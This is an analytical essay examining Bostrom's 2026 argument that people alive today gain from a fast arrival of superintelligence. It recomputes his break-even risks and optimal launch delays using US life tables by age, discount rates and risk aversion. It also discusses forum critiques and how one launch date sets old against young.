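# Age, Illness and the Speed of AI: Whose Risk Tradeoff Developers and Investors Act On

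## The argument that people alive today gain from fast AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Several companies are trying to build both, and many researchers fear that such a system could kill everyone if it ended up with the wrong goals. Debates about how fast to build them usually weigh that danger against ordinary gains such as economic growth. Another argument for speed is that most people alive today will die of age or disease unless medicine advances very fast. If superintelligence could bring those advances, delay would also lead to deaths, and a person might sensibly accept a real chance of catastrophe to get them in time.

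*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the fullest statement of this argument so far. The paper favours haste, although the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make AI risk a respectable subject. The economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the paper's abstract in February 2026 (*Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026). The reasoning is older than the paper and depends on a choice about whose lives to count.

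### Whose lives count

Suppose a government could launch superintelligence today with a 10% chance of killing everyone, or wait a century and cut that chance to 1%. Suppose also that a successful launch would let people live about 1,400 years, and that nobody alive today would survive the wait.

On a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who exist now, the government should launch today. Someone with 40 years left can expect about 1,260 years if it launches immediately and 40 if it waits. This is our own calculation, which assumes a 90% chance of 1,400 years after an immediate launch and an ordinary remaining life otherwise.

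An impersonal view also counts possible future people, so extinction means losing all the lives that would have followed. Suppose a trillion people would come after us if humanity survived, each living just as long. Waiting a century adds nine percentage points to the chance that they exist, an expected gain of 90 billion lives, or about eleven times the number alive today (own arithmetic, taking the present population as eight billion). On this view the government should wait, even though the facts of the case are the same under both views.

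### "Astronomical Waste" and its passage on existing people

Bostrom became known for arguing from the impersonal perspective. His essay "Astronomical Waste", published in the journal *Utilitas* in 2003, argues that utilitarians should always put safety ahead of speed. He estimates that our local supercluster of galaxies could support about 10^23 human beings, so every second of delay in settling it forfeits more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause lasts years or decades. Such a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is one per cent of a billion.

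That conclusion became a foundation for the view that AI needs special caution. Opponents of this view also treat the conclusion as foundational. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies it as the origin of the claim that AI calls for a different framework from housing, medicine or even war.

Near its end, Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" considers a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist or will exist. For her, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, by perhaps 40 years each. Bostrom places that loss in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease, so she has no reason to let it dominate everything else. But he adds that some people now living might survive long enough to enjoy an enormously better future, through a technological breakthrough or an end to ageing, and he thinks it would be overconfident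 to put the chance below about 1%. Because people alive today could gain a great deal, but only if they live long enough, she should care about speed and must balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

This is, in outline, the argument made in 2026, twenty-three years later. In between, others studied the same tradeoff, mostly from an impersonal perspective, and Bostrom lists them in a footnote. A 2021 essay by D. Binder weighed a steady background risk against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence, and found that the best time to launch is when the yearly rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. In 2024 the economist Charles Jones asked how long a planner should run an AI that speeds growth but might cause human extinction, and found that the planner tolerates far more risk if the AI also lowers death rates.

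In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes on AI risk, calls the new paper a bit of a shock to those who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, though he had noticed hints in an October 2025 interview. Readers who remembered the 2003 passage had less reason to be shocked. Bostrom has expanded a few paragraphs on existing people into a whole paper, and he now leaves the impersonal case to future work.

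### The 2026 argument, premise by premise

Bostrom argues against calls to pause or ban AI development, especially the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares urge a global ban. He replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

He starts from the premise that the world without superintelligence is already deadly. About 170,000 people die each day, or some 62 million a year (own arithmetic). He estimates that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, subtracting a median age of a little over 30 from a world life expectancy at birth of about 73 and rounding. The subtraction is crude because childhood deaths lower life expectancy at birth, and anyone who has reached 30 has already escaped them, but a few years either way would not change the argument.

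Bostrom then supposes that an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that does what people intend, could cure disease and reverse ageing. He assumes that everybody's mortality hazard (the chance of dying in a given year) would fall permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That hazard is roughly 0.07% a year, which implies an average remaining life of about 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). People would still die, mostly of accidents and violence, but he thinks 1,400 years is conservative because superintelligence could prevent many of those deaths as well. When he posted the paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, he conceded in the comments that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate the point.

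Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Several critics had likened building AGI to Russian roulette, but a roulette player is healthy and could simply put down the gun. Without surgery, the heart patient might have months to live, with a small but cumulative daily risk of death. Surgery carries a much larger immediate risk of death, but offers many healthier years if it works. If a better surgeon is on the way, the patient may do well to wait, but must survive until then. The heart disease stands for ordinary mortality, and the better surgeon for progress in AI safety.

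Bostrom concludes that people now alive can expect longer lives if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, even under pessimistic assumptions about its dangers. In his simplest model, which compares launching now with never launching, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

### The premises that carry the weight

A figure that high is a reason to check the assumptions, and most of it comes from the 1,400 years. Bostrom runs the same comparison with a gain of only 20 years of life, as if AI improved medicine but left ageing alone, and the threshold drops from 97% to 33%. With no gain in the length or quality of life, it would be zero. So the argument still holds in weaker form if superintelligence achieves less than hoped, but it depends on a large medical benefit that reaches people generally. If only 3,000 billionaires got the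 1,400 years, average life expectancy across eight billion people would rise by about four and a half hours (own arithmetic, adapting a forum reader's example).

The benefit also has to come quickly. Bostrom assumes in his equations that everyone's mortality falls at the moment of a successful launch. Elsewhere in the paper, he doubts that AI just short of AGI would cut death rates soon, because new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then spread around the world. Superintelligence might shorten both stages, but he doesn't model any lag, and a lag would matter most to the people with the least time left.

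The argument also assumes that nothing other than AGI will save people alive today in time. Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years without AGI, it might make sense to delay launch for 50 years, because about as many people would die during that wait as now die in nine and a half years (own arithmetic: five years at the present rate and 45 at a tenth of it). In his tables, the effect is smaller when he values each later year of life 3% less than the one before, and larger when he uses a rate of 1.5% and the initial danger is high.

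Bostrom never gives a probability that a breakthrough in longevity medicine will happen. A forum reader pointed out that his paper has eight scenarios for safety progress but treats the main alternative route to longer life as a side check. Bostrom answered that advances in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline for existing people, but that technical progress had been slow so far. It is a fair guess that progress will stay slow, but that guess is much safer for the next ten years than for the next fifty, so an 80-year-old can rely on it more than a 20-year-old can.

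Critics objected most to the assumption that only the life-years of existing people count, weighted by quality. One forum commenter said the framework settles the answer in advance, because gambling on AI follows once you assume that humanity may gamble almost anything on the present generation's survival and that only AI can deliver it. Others objected that living people also want things that life-years don't measure, such as the world continuing after them. Another reader reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a catastrophe probability of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the launch moved from 8 months away to 11 years away, and the people who waited could still expect to live about 1,000 years. This result is unpublished, but Bostrom's formula reproduces it (own arithmetic). The calculation favours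 delay, because it finds the longest wait such people would accept rather than the wait they would like best, but even so, a fairly small concern for future generations removes most of the urgency.

Bostrom argues in his defence that real societies come closer to the person-affecting view than his critics admit. He notes that governments spend far more on amenities for present citizens than on storing nuclear waste safely, and that they leave their debts to later generations. His chief opponent in the thread replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive ends their days happily, and that hardly any elected politician would accept such indifference. I think the opponent has the stronger argument on the evidence offered, because Bostrom's examples show only that societies care less about future people.

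### Bostrom's limits, and his advice

Bostrom hedges the result in several places. In a note at the start of the forum version, he says he had also planned an impersonal analysis but set it aside for future work that "might never get done". In his replies there, he says he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but sees it as one component of a more plausible mixed view. He also says it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on his simplest model. He calls it "clear" in the working paper, but "plausible" in the forum version, that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. He also writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

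Häggström regards the restriction to existing people as a deniability clause that lets Bostrom disown the reckless reading while the paper encourages it, and he holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half first. The text only partly supports this complaint. Bostrom states the restriction in the abstract and again at the start of his conclusions, in the same paragraph that calls surgery the right analogy. But the sentence about surgery does not repeat the restriction, so a reader who sees it alone could take it for his verdict on the whole question.

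Bostrom's advice is less hasty than the title of Häggström's essay suggests. He sums it up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until AGI exists, then being ready to pause briefly before deploying it in full. He argues that safety researchers now have to work on weaker precursors. Once they have the real system, they can probe it, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work, so he expects safety to improve rapidly at first and then more slowly. Delay therefore adds the most safety early in that period, and in many of his scenarios the best pause lasts months or a few years.

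Bostrom is warier of pauses that governments impose. Work might move to less careful developers or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the halt, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent. One forum critic objected that much of this list describes pauses that fail, which is a reason to design a pause well but only a weak argument against one that works. Bostrom presents the items on the list as possible side effects and gives no probabilities for them.

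All of this treats the world's population as a single patient with 40 years to live. Late in the paper, Bostrom drops that simplification and writes that "the prudentially optimal timing for superintelligence is not the same for everyone", where "prudentially" means judged by a person's own interests. The old and the sick may die before a cautious launch, while the young and healthy have time to wait for a safer one. He says outright that this puts different groups in conflict over the launch date.

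## What a 20-year-old, a 40-year-old and an 80-year-old stand to gain or lose

Bostrom explains whether age makes the best launch date earlier or later, but he doesn't work out dates for people of particular ages. His equations make this fairly easy, because the main personal fact in them is how long somebody would live without AGI. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) puts an American's average remaining life at 59.7 years at age 20, 41.0 years at 40 and 9.4 years at 80.

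These round to 60, 40 and 9 years. The 40-year-old then matches Bostrom's average person, so his published tables can serve as a check. Figures below without a named source are this report's own calculations. Unless stated otherwise, they keep his assumption that a successful launch immediately gives everyone an average of 1,400 more years of life.

### Launching now or never

For Bostrom's average person, launching now beats never launching if the probability of catastrophe is below about 97%. Launching gives an expected 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of success, while never launching gives an ordinary remaining life. The two are equal when the probability of catastrophe is 1 − (years left ÷ 1,400), which is about 96% for the 20-year-old and about 99% for the 80-year-old.

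Age barely matters here, because 1,400 years is far longer than either the 20-year-old's 60 years or the 80-year-old's nine. The 20-year-old needs a chance of success nearly seven times as high as the 80-year-old does, but both thresholds are low, at 4.3% and 0.6%.

If success adds just 20 years, the break-even risk is 25% for the 20-year-old, 33% for the 40-year-old and 69% for the 80-year-old. The risk is higher for the 80-year-old because he or she has only nine years to lose, while the 20-year-old has 60. If all years after AGI are also twice as good as present ones, the gap narrows again, and the break-even risks are about 63%, 67% and 84%. Bostrom's forum version gives the same 67% for a person with 40 years left.

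How much age matters in deciding whether to launch superintelligence at all therefore depends on how far superintelligence would advance medicine. If it would cure diseases but not slow ageing, young and old are likely to disagree sharply about whether to launch. If it would end ageing, they are likely to agree on that question but disagree about when to launch.

### The best time to wait

A person can also wait for better odds, at the risk of dying first. If the launch comes after t years, her expected remaining life has two parts. One is the time she lives before the launch. The other is 1,400 years, multiplied by the chance that she is still alive at t and by the chance that the launch succeeds. Bostrom finds the delay that makes the total largest:

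t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

- t* is the best delay in years, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- p₀ is the catastrophe probability if the launch happened today.
- m₀ is the mortality hazard before AGI. Bostrom sets it at 1 divided by the years a person has left, so it is 1/40, or 2.5% a year, for the 40-year-old.
- m₁ is the hazard after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400, or about 0.07% a year.
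- r is the rate of safety progress in continuous form. If the catastrophe probability falls by 10% each year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't pay and the best date is today.

For the 40-year-old, with a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, m₀ + r is 0.130 and m₀ − m₁ is 0.0243, a ratio of 5.37. Multiplying by 0.2 gives 1.07, whose logarithm is 0.071, and dividing that by 0.105 gives 0.67 years, or about eight months. With a starting risk of 50%, the same steps give 9.4 years. The corresponding cells in Bostrom's forum version are 8.1 months and 9.4 years, so the formula reproduces his results.

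Under the formula, the 20-year-old should wait about 4 years before launch if the starting risk is 20%, and 12.7 years if it is 50%. The 80-year-old should launch at once in both cases, though only narrowly at 50%, where the bracket comes to 0.98. Although the two ages hardly differed on whether to launch, their best launch dates are more than a decade apart at 50% risk.

The formula rests on a simple rule. Suppose the catastrophe probability has come down to p, and a person is considering a little more delay. For each year of delay, she gains the year itself, which she lives before the launch. She also gains a cut of rp in the chance of catastrophe, worth 1,400rp years to her. Against that, she runs a chance h of dying first, where h is her mortality hazard at that moment, and death would cost her the 1,400(1 − p) years that a launch now would bring. Delay stops paying when gain and cost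 are equal:

1 + 1,400rp = 1,400h(1 − p)

Dividing by 1,400 turns the first term into m₁. Solving for p then gives the stopping risk, the catastrophe probability below which further waiting costs a person more than it gains:

stopping risk = (h − m₁) / (h + r)

A person should wait while the probability of catastrophe is above her stopping risk and launch once it falls below. With Bostrom's hazards, the stopping risk is 13% for the 20-year-old, 19% for the 40-year-old and 51% for the 80-year-old. If the probability starts at 20%, the 40-year-old should therefore wait eight months, the time it takes to fall to 19%.

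### The hazard that people actually face

The weak point is m₀. A 20-year-old with an average of 60 years left has far less than a one-in-60 chance of dying this year, because mortality is very low at 20 and climbs steeply in old age. With a constant hazard of 1/60, about 15% of 20-year-olds would be dead by 30, and about 13% would still be alive at 140.

This mistake doesn't affect break-even risk, which depends only on the total number of years left. It does affect the best delay, which depends on the chance of dying during the wait. Arias and colleagues list that chance for every year of age, which allows a direct comparison. In the table, the rows marked "constant hazard" use Bostrom's method and the others use the American death rates.

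| | 20-year-old | 40-year-old | 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly hazard, constant | 1.7% | 2.5% | 11% |
| Chance of dying this year, life table | 0.07% | 0.22% | 4.6% |
| Dead within ten years, constant hazard | 15% | 22% | 67% |
| Dead within ten years, life table | 0.9% | 2.8% | 56% |
| Stopping risk today, constant hazard | 13% | 19% | 51% |
| Stopping risk today, life table | 0% | 1.4% | 30% |

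The constant hazard is more than 20 times too high for the 20-year-old and about 11 times too high for the 40-year-old. The 20-year-old's real chance of dying this year is 0.0714%, the same rate Bostrom assumes for everyone after a successful launch. On his assumptions, a launch this year would not make her any safer from ordinary causes of death, so her stopping risk is zero.

Her hazard rises with age, and so does her stopping risk. To find the best delay, we recompute the stopping risk at each later age and look for the year when the falling catastrophe probability meets it. From a starting risk of 20%, that happens after about 23 years, when she is 43 and both figures are a little under 2%. From a starting risk of 50%, it takes about 29 years. With a constant hazard, the wait from 20% was 4 years.

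Waiting 23 years is worthwhile for the 20-year-old because she has only a 3% chance of dying in that time, while the catastrophe probability falls from 20% to 1.8%. Her overall chance of reaching the long life rises from 80% to 95%. The 40-year-old should wait about 15 years at a starting risk of 20% and 19 years at 50%. If the 80-year-old waited 15 years, he would have only a 17% chance of being alive for the launch. He should still launch at once at 20%. At 50%, his wait rises from zero to about three years, because the constant hazard overstated his risk of dying too.

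At a starting risk of 20%, Bostrom's formula favours an immediate launch for anyone over about 45. Correcting it with the life table raises that age to about 75.

Bostrom's general finding that very slow safety progress favours an early launch, because waiting reduces the risk so little, also fails for the young. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of only 1% a year, the 20-year-old should launch now under his formula, but wait about 25 years using the life table. The risk would fall only to about 16% in that time, but that drop of four percentage points is slightly larger than her risk of dying while she waits.

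Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years for the length of life after AGI is somewhat arbitrary, but it affects timing much less than it affected the break-even risk. If success let people live forever, the 20-year-old's wait at a starting risk of 20% would shorten only from 23 years to 21.

These waits are rough estimates. Arias and colleagues describe their table as a snapshot, which applies the death rates of 2024 to a person's whole life. If medicine improves without AGI, a person now aged 20 will face lower rates at 43 than people of 43 face today, so her best wait would be longer. The table also covers only one rich country and averages over large differences within it. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses rates for 2023, puts the yearly chance of death at 20 at 0.12% for men and 0.04% for women. A young woman's chance stays below Bostrom's post-AGI rate until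 she is 28. At a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is about 25 years for a 20-year-old woman and about 21 years for a 20-year-old man.

Ethnic differences are larger. Arias and colleagues report survival at five-year intervals for several groups, and average hazards over those intervals imply a wait of about 20 years for a 40-year-old Asian American and about eight years for a 40-year-old American Indian or Alaska Native. An illness that leaves someone an average of one year to live would outweigh all of these differences. Bostrom's method then gives a stopping risk of about 90%, so waiting would pay only if catastrophe were almost certain.

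### Discounting, a better life and risk aversion

In the calculations so far, a year of life at age 900 counts as much as next year. Bostrom also applies his 3% yearly discount to later years. The discount represents pure impatience, since his model already accounts for the chance of dying before then.

Discounting future years at 3% greatly changes the choice between now and never, because an average of 1,400 future years is then worth about 33 present ones. With the American death rates, ordinary remaining life is worth about 27 years to a 20-year-old, 23 to a 40-year-old and eight to an 80-year-old. The break-even risks fall roughly from 96% to 17% for the 20-year-old, from 97% to 30% for the 40-year-old and from 99% to 76% for the 80-year-old. Age now matters a great deal, even though superintelligence still ends ageing. Young and old nearly agree only if they value very distant years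 almost as highly as the next few.

The effect on timing is smaller. If ρ is the discount rate, the stopping risk becomes (h − m₁) / (h + ρ + r). The larger denominator lowers this risk, so people wait longer, though the three people here wait only a year or two more.

A third assumption has the opposite effect. If life after AGI is twice as good as life now, and the 3% discount rate still applies, the 20-year-old's best wait at a starting risk of 20% drops from 25 years to five. Neither the better life nor the discounting causes this drop alone. Without discounting, the better life shortens her wait by only about a year, because she still gets the good years, a little later. With discounting, each year of delay cuts the value of life after AGI by about 3%, far more than her 0.07% chance of dying that year does.

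Most of the 20-year-old's hurry comes from impatience, meaning that she discounts future years. Bostrom points out that discounting can speed up a launch when life after AGI is sufficiently better than life before it, and for the young a modest improvement is enough. In the extreme case where life after AGI is immeasurably better, she would launch today at any risk up to about 23% with discounting, so she would accept a risk of 20%. Without discounting, her limit would be below 1%.

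A 3% annual discount rate means a 20-year-old cares about half as much about being happy at 43 as about being happy today. Some people may feel that way, but a 20-year-old who does could reasonably regret it at 43. Bostrom offers the rate as a common assumption and doesn't defend it for this use.

His last adjustment is for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, though the average outcome is no worse than declining. Bostrom therefore lets each extra year add less value than the last, using a standard curve in which the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74. The power is 1 minus a measure of risk aversion, which he sets at 0.26 and varies between 0.15 and 0.35 based on studies in health economics. With no discounting, 1,400 years are worth about ten times as much as 60 years on this curve,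 compared with 23 times on a simple count. The break-even risks fall to about 90% for the 20-year-old, 93% for the 40-year-old and 98% for the 80-year-old.

The next table adds the assumptions one at a time, with safety progress of 10% a year throughout. Each cell gives the best wait for a starting risk of 20%, then for 50%. The average-person column comes from Bostrom's forum version, and the others come from putting the American death rates into his equations.

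| Assumptions | Bostrom's average person | 20-year-old | 40-year-old | 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life only | 8 months; 9.4 years | 23; 29 years | 15; 19 years | none; 3 years |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 2.6; 11.3 years | 25; 30 years | 16; 21 years | none; 4 years |
| Adding a life twice as good | none; 6.7 years | 5; 14 years | 4; 12 years | none; 3 years |
| Adding risk aversion | 1.1; 8.4 years | 7; 15 years | 7; 14 years | a few weeks; 4 years |

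Risk aversion lengthens the waits by a few years at most. This is partly because discounting has already reduced the gain from 1,400 years to the equivalent of 33, or 65 once quality of life doubles, which leaves less for risk aversion to reduce.

The last row is the strongest case for haste among people under 50. It combines all of Bostrom's adjustments, and the 20-year-old and the 40-year-old still wait only about seven years at a starting risk of 20%. It also shows how much the constant hazard matters. In Bostrom's version, the average person launches when the catastrophe probability has fallen to 17.9% from a starting risk of 20%, or to 20.6% from 50%. With realistic death rates, the 40-year-old waits until it falls to about 10% and 12%, respectively.

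In all four rows, the young wait longer than the old, or equally long to the nearest year, and the 80-year-old launches more or less immediately at a risk of 20%. The young person's wait is much less certain, ranging from 5 to 25 years at the same starting risk, depending mostly on how impatient she is and how good she expects life after AGI to be.

### "Immortality or death by AGI"

*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, an anonymous Effective Altruism Forum essay also known as "Immortality or death by AGI", had already used US life tables to model how a particular person's life is likely to end. It takes the launch date from forecasts rather than trying to find the best one.

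The model simulates many random futures starting in 2023. In each one, people die at the rates in the US mortality table for men until AGI arrives. The model draws the arrival date from a curve with a median of 2034, which the author fitted by eye to forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus. The chance that humanity survives AGI is higher the later AGI arrives, and levels off at 98%. If humanity survives, there is an 80% chance that AGI solves ageing, after a delay that averages five years. People keep dying at the old rates during the delay.

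For the author, an American born in 2001, the results were:

- a 35% chance of dying from AGI
- a 43% chance of living to see ageing solved
- a 10% chance of dying before AGI arrives
- an 11% chance of surviving AGI in a world that never solves ageing
- a 1% chance of surviving AGI but dying before the cure comes

The forecast is pessimistic, since its first figure implies that someone alive when AGI arrives has a 39% chance of dying from it (this report's calculation). The earlier people were born, the more likely they are to die before AGI. For those born after about 1970, the two most likely outcomes are death from AGI and the option of a very long life. The forecast gives someone born around 1990 about a 40% chance of having that option.

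An alternative set of assumptions is closer to conventional opinion, with AGI arriving much later and the chance of catastrophe falling from 15% in 2023 to 1% by 2060. The estimated chance of dying from AGI then drops to between 1% and 4% for most people, and the most likely outcomes are dying before AGI and living to see ageing solved. Older people lose more if AGI arrives later.

Under those second assumptions, the risk falls from 15% to 1% over 37 years, which is safety progress of about 7% a year. At that rate and without discounting, the stopping rule implies that a person aged 20 in 2023 should want AGI in about 2047, when the risk would be roughly 2.5%. The median arrival date in the first forecast is 13 years earlier, and the median in the second, 2056, is nine years later.

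Several of the inputs are weak. The author roughly estimated the survival odds and gave the 80% figure for solving ageing "without much thinking about it". The later timeline is twice as long as the Metaculus one in the summary but three times as long in the section on assumptions. Three times must be right, because the Metaculus median was 11 years away and 2056 is 33 years after 2023. The author also calls the men's life table very similar to the women's, though the Social Security Administration gives young men nearly three times young women's yearly risk of death. This hardly affects the results for people in their twenties, because few of either sex die in the next decade, but it matters more for the old.

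The five-year average for solving ageing drew the sharpest criticism. One commenter called it "an extremely wild claim", arguing that researchers have barely slowed ageing even in parts of the body, and that experiments take time because people have to age during them.

Bostrom's equations leave out the lag between a successful launch and a cure. If a launch came today and the cure took an average of five years, which is optimistic, about a quarter of 80-year-olds would die before it arrived. The lag lowers the benefit they can expect from a launch, but it also makes each further year of waiting more harmful, because someone who is 81 at launch is less likely to survive until the cure than someone who is 80. The 80-year-old's stopping risk rises from about 30% to about 40%. The 20-year-old would almost certainly live to see the cure, so her figures barely change and the gap between the two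 widens.

The essay's author expected readers to conclude that they should speed up AGI to live to see it, and added an appendix that argues against this by comparing it with other ways one person can improve the odds. Working on AI safety makes people more likely to survive AGI rather than die in a catastrophe, and cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save about 8,000 present lives in expectation. Living carefully might raise a person's chance of living until AGI by about one percentage point. Speeding up AGI helps people who would otherwise have died before it arrived but makes catastrophe more likely for everyone else, and the author guesses that it is the worse choice even for the vast majority of purely selfish people.

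A second commenter was less sure, and warned that the prospect of immortality could tempt selfish people to take the bet even when a delay would be better for everyone. The life-table results suggest that this temptation depends on age. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, a selfish person under about 75 who counts all years equally gains by waiting, and the young gain a lot. People older than that do better if AGI is launched at once, as do many younger people who discount the future and expect life after AGI to be far better than life today.

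## One launch date for old and young

AGI would arrive for everybody at once. An 80-year-old who would launch today and a 20-year-old who would rather wait two decades cannot each have their own date, so anyone choosing a date has to combine their interests. Most of Bostrom's analysis uses a single average person with 40 years left to live. That average doesn't show how many people would prefer an earlier or later launch, or how much each group has to lose.

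The median age in the world is a little over 30, so slightly less than half of all people are under 30. Suppose that, on average, people under 30 have 60 years left, people aged 30 to 64 have 32, and the tenth of the world aged 65 or over has 13. These are round assumptions chosen to fit a world life expectancy of about 73, and the last column is calculated from them (own arithmetic).

| Age now | Share of people | Average years left | Share of all remaining years |
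|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 49% | 60 | 67% |
| 30 to 64 | 41% | 32 | 30% |
| 65 and over | 10% | 13 | 3% |

The young account for about two thirds of the years that people now alive can expect to live, and the old for about 3%. If the young are assumed to have five fewer years left, their share falls only to 65%.

In a catastrophe, each group would lose those years. The gain from a successful launch would be divided differently, because Bostrom assumes everyone would get 1,400 years regardless of age. Nearly half of that gain would go to people under 30 and a tenth to people over 65, in proportion to their numbers.

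People will also die during a delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people will die in the next ten years, equal to nearly 8% of the eight billion now alive (own arithmetic). The actual total will probably be higher because the world is ageing, and a small share of it will be children not yet born. If four in ten people over 65 die in that time, they will account for 320 million deaths, about half the total, although they are only a tenth of the population.

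### The best date for the total

The stopping rule for one person also applies to a whole population. The stopping risk is still (h − m₁) / (h + r), but h is now the share of the population that dies in a year.

Bostrom's figure of 62 million deaths a year is 0.78% of the world's eight billion people. But his average person has an annual mortality hazard of 2.5%, which would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times as many. With a hazard of 0.78%, the stopping risk is 6.2% instead of 19%.

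If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and safety progress cuts it by 10% a year, it takes 11 years to fall to 6.2%. The wait is closer to ten years if only people alive today count, because their death rate will rise as they age. Bostrom's tables give eight months. With a starting risk of 50%, the wait is about 17 years, compared with his 9.4 (own arithmetic).

His other adjustments still matter a good deal. With a 3% discount rate and a life after AGI that is twice as good, the best date for the total is only about two years away if the starting risk is 20%, and 11 years away if it is 50%. Without these adjustments, a ten-year wait is a compromise that suits neither the oldest nor the youngest. More than half of today's 80-year-olds would be dead by then, and the 20-year-old would prefer to wait about twice as long.

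A reader in the LessWrong discussion of the paper worried that such a calculation would postpone the launch forever. If the best wait is three years today, it might be three years again next year, for the people alive then. That doesn't follow while safety keeps improving, because the risk will have fallen by next year. Counting people born during the wait lengthens it by about a year, from ten years to 11.

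Bostrom raises a related but stronger worry in a footnote. If the people who control the launch are always neither very old nor very sick, each new set of them will have its own reasons to delay. At American death rates, a 20-year-old's stopping risk is zero, so a body that always served the interests of 20-year-olds would never launch.

### Extra weight for people who are worse off

So far a year of life has counted the same whoever gets it. Prioritarianism instead holds that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, and Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes right, and the old and the sick are also less able to wait for better odds.

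He keeps this separate from the idea that extra years bring diminishing returns. A poor person may benefit more from a hundred dollars than a rich person does, but a prioritarian would rather give it to the poor person even if both would benefit equally. The same goes for an extra year of life.

The effect of priority for the old on the launch date depends on how much extra weight they get, which Bostrom doesn't specify. If people over 65 account for half of each year's deaths and each of them counts double, the wait from a starting risk of 20% shortens from 11 years to about eight. An immediate launch would be best only if each old person counted well over ten times as much as a younger one (own arithmetic).

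Bostrom argues that giving priority to the poor would favour speed, even though poor countries have young populations and the young gain by waiting. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. He says the gap is smaller in average remaining years across whole populations, but people in poor countries still have less time left.

He cites demographic work for this but gives no country figures, and the subtraction he used for the world casts doubt on it. Subtracting median age from life expectancy gives 42 years left in a poor country where those figures are 18 and 60, and 40 years in a rich one where they are 43 and 83. These numbers are illustrative but plausible, and they reverse the gap. His other point about the poor still holds, that people with hard lives stand to gain more from a better world.

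Bostrom ranks people by how they would fare without AGI. A prioritarian could instead rank them by how their lives turn out. The worst off would then be those whom a failed launch kills at five or at 20, and giving them priority favours waiting.

### Who is worse off, the old or the young?

Even on Bostrom's way of looking, it isn't obvious that the old are worse off. He considers four measures.

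Giving extra weight to the worse off brings the launch forward if we measure by years left, which clearly makes the old worse off, but it favors delay if we measure by years already lived, which makes the young worse off.

Bostrom thinks that counting years already lived is a mistake. He gives the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic condition, which will kill both at 30. A single dose of a therapy would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because he has lived fewer years. Their claims seem equal, or perhaps the 20-year-old's is stronger, since he has only ten years left.

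The example shows that the years someone has already lived don't matter by themselves. But both people in it have the same total lifespan, 30 years without the therapy and 50 with it. When AGI is launched, the totals will differ. A 20-year-old who dies in a catastrophe next year will have lived 21 years, and an 80-year-old who dies while waiting will have lived more than 80. Someone can therefore agree with Bostrom about the therapy and still think the 20-year-old has suffered the greater misfortune.

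That person is comparing total years, Bostrom's third measure, which he prefers to years already had. He argues that it too favours an earlier launch, at least in rich countries. The old have survived everything that kills people early, but the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. Extrapolating recent gains, he expects total lifespan to form a U-shaped curve when plotted against current age, with the lowest point at about 80. Most people are well under 80, so on the whole he counts the young as more fortunate and gives them less weight. For poor countries, where many infants die, he says the result is unclear without a detailed analysis.

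On the American figures for 2024, the order is reversed. A 20-year-old can expect to reach 79.7, a 40-year-old 81.0 and an 80-year-old 89.4. To match the 80-year-old, the 20-year-old would need nearly ten extra years from medical progress, and the 40-year-old would need more than eight, with two decades less to get them. That could happen, but Bostrom offers no calculation, and without one the total-years measure gives extra weight to the young and so favours delay.

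Bostrom adds a case in which the measure would favour speed much more strongly. In this case, a breakthrough in life extension is coming in some number of years even without AGI. People who live to see it can expect two centuries or more of life, so people who will die just before it are far less fortunate than everyone else. They would gain most from an early launch, and a prioritarian would weight their interests heavily. But he accepts that the prospect of such a breakthrough is also a reason to wait.

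### The "full cup" and fair innings

Bostrom's last measure, the "full cup" view, treats a life as a cup with a limited capacity. Dying before about 70 is bad, but living far beyond 70 doesn't make anyone much better off. This removes much of the value of superintelligence, most of which came from very long lives. The young count as worse off because they aren't guaranteed 70 years, and they are also the ones with something to lose. Bostrom accepts that the best launch date would then be significantly later.

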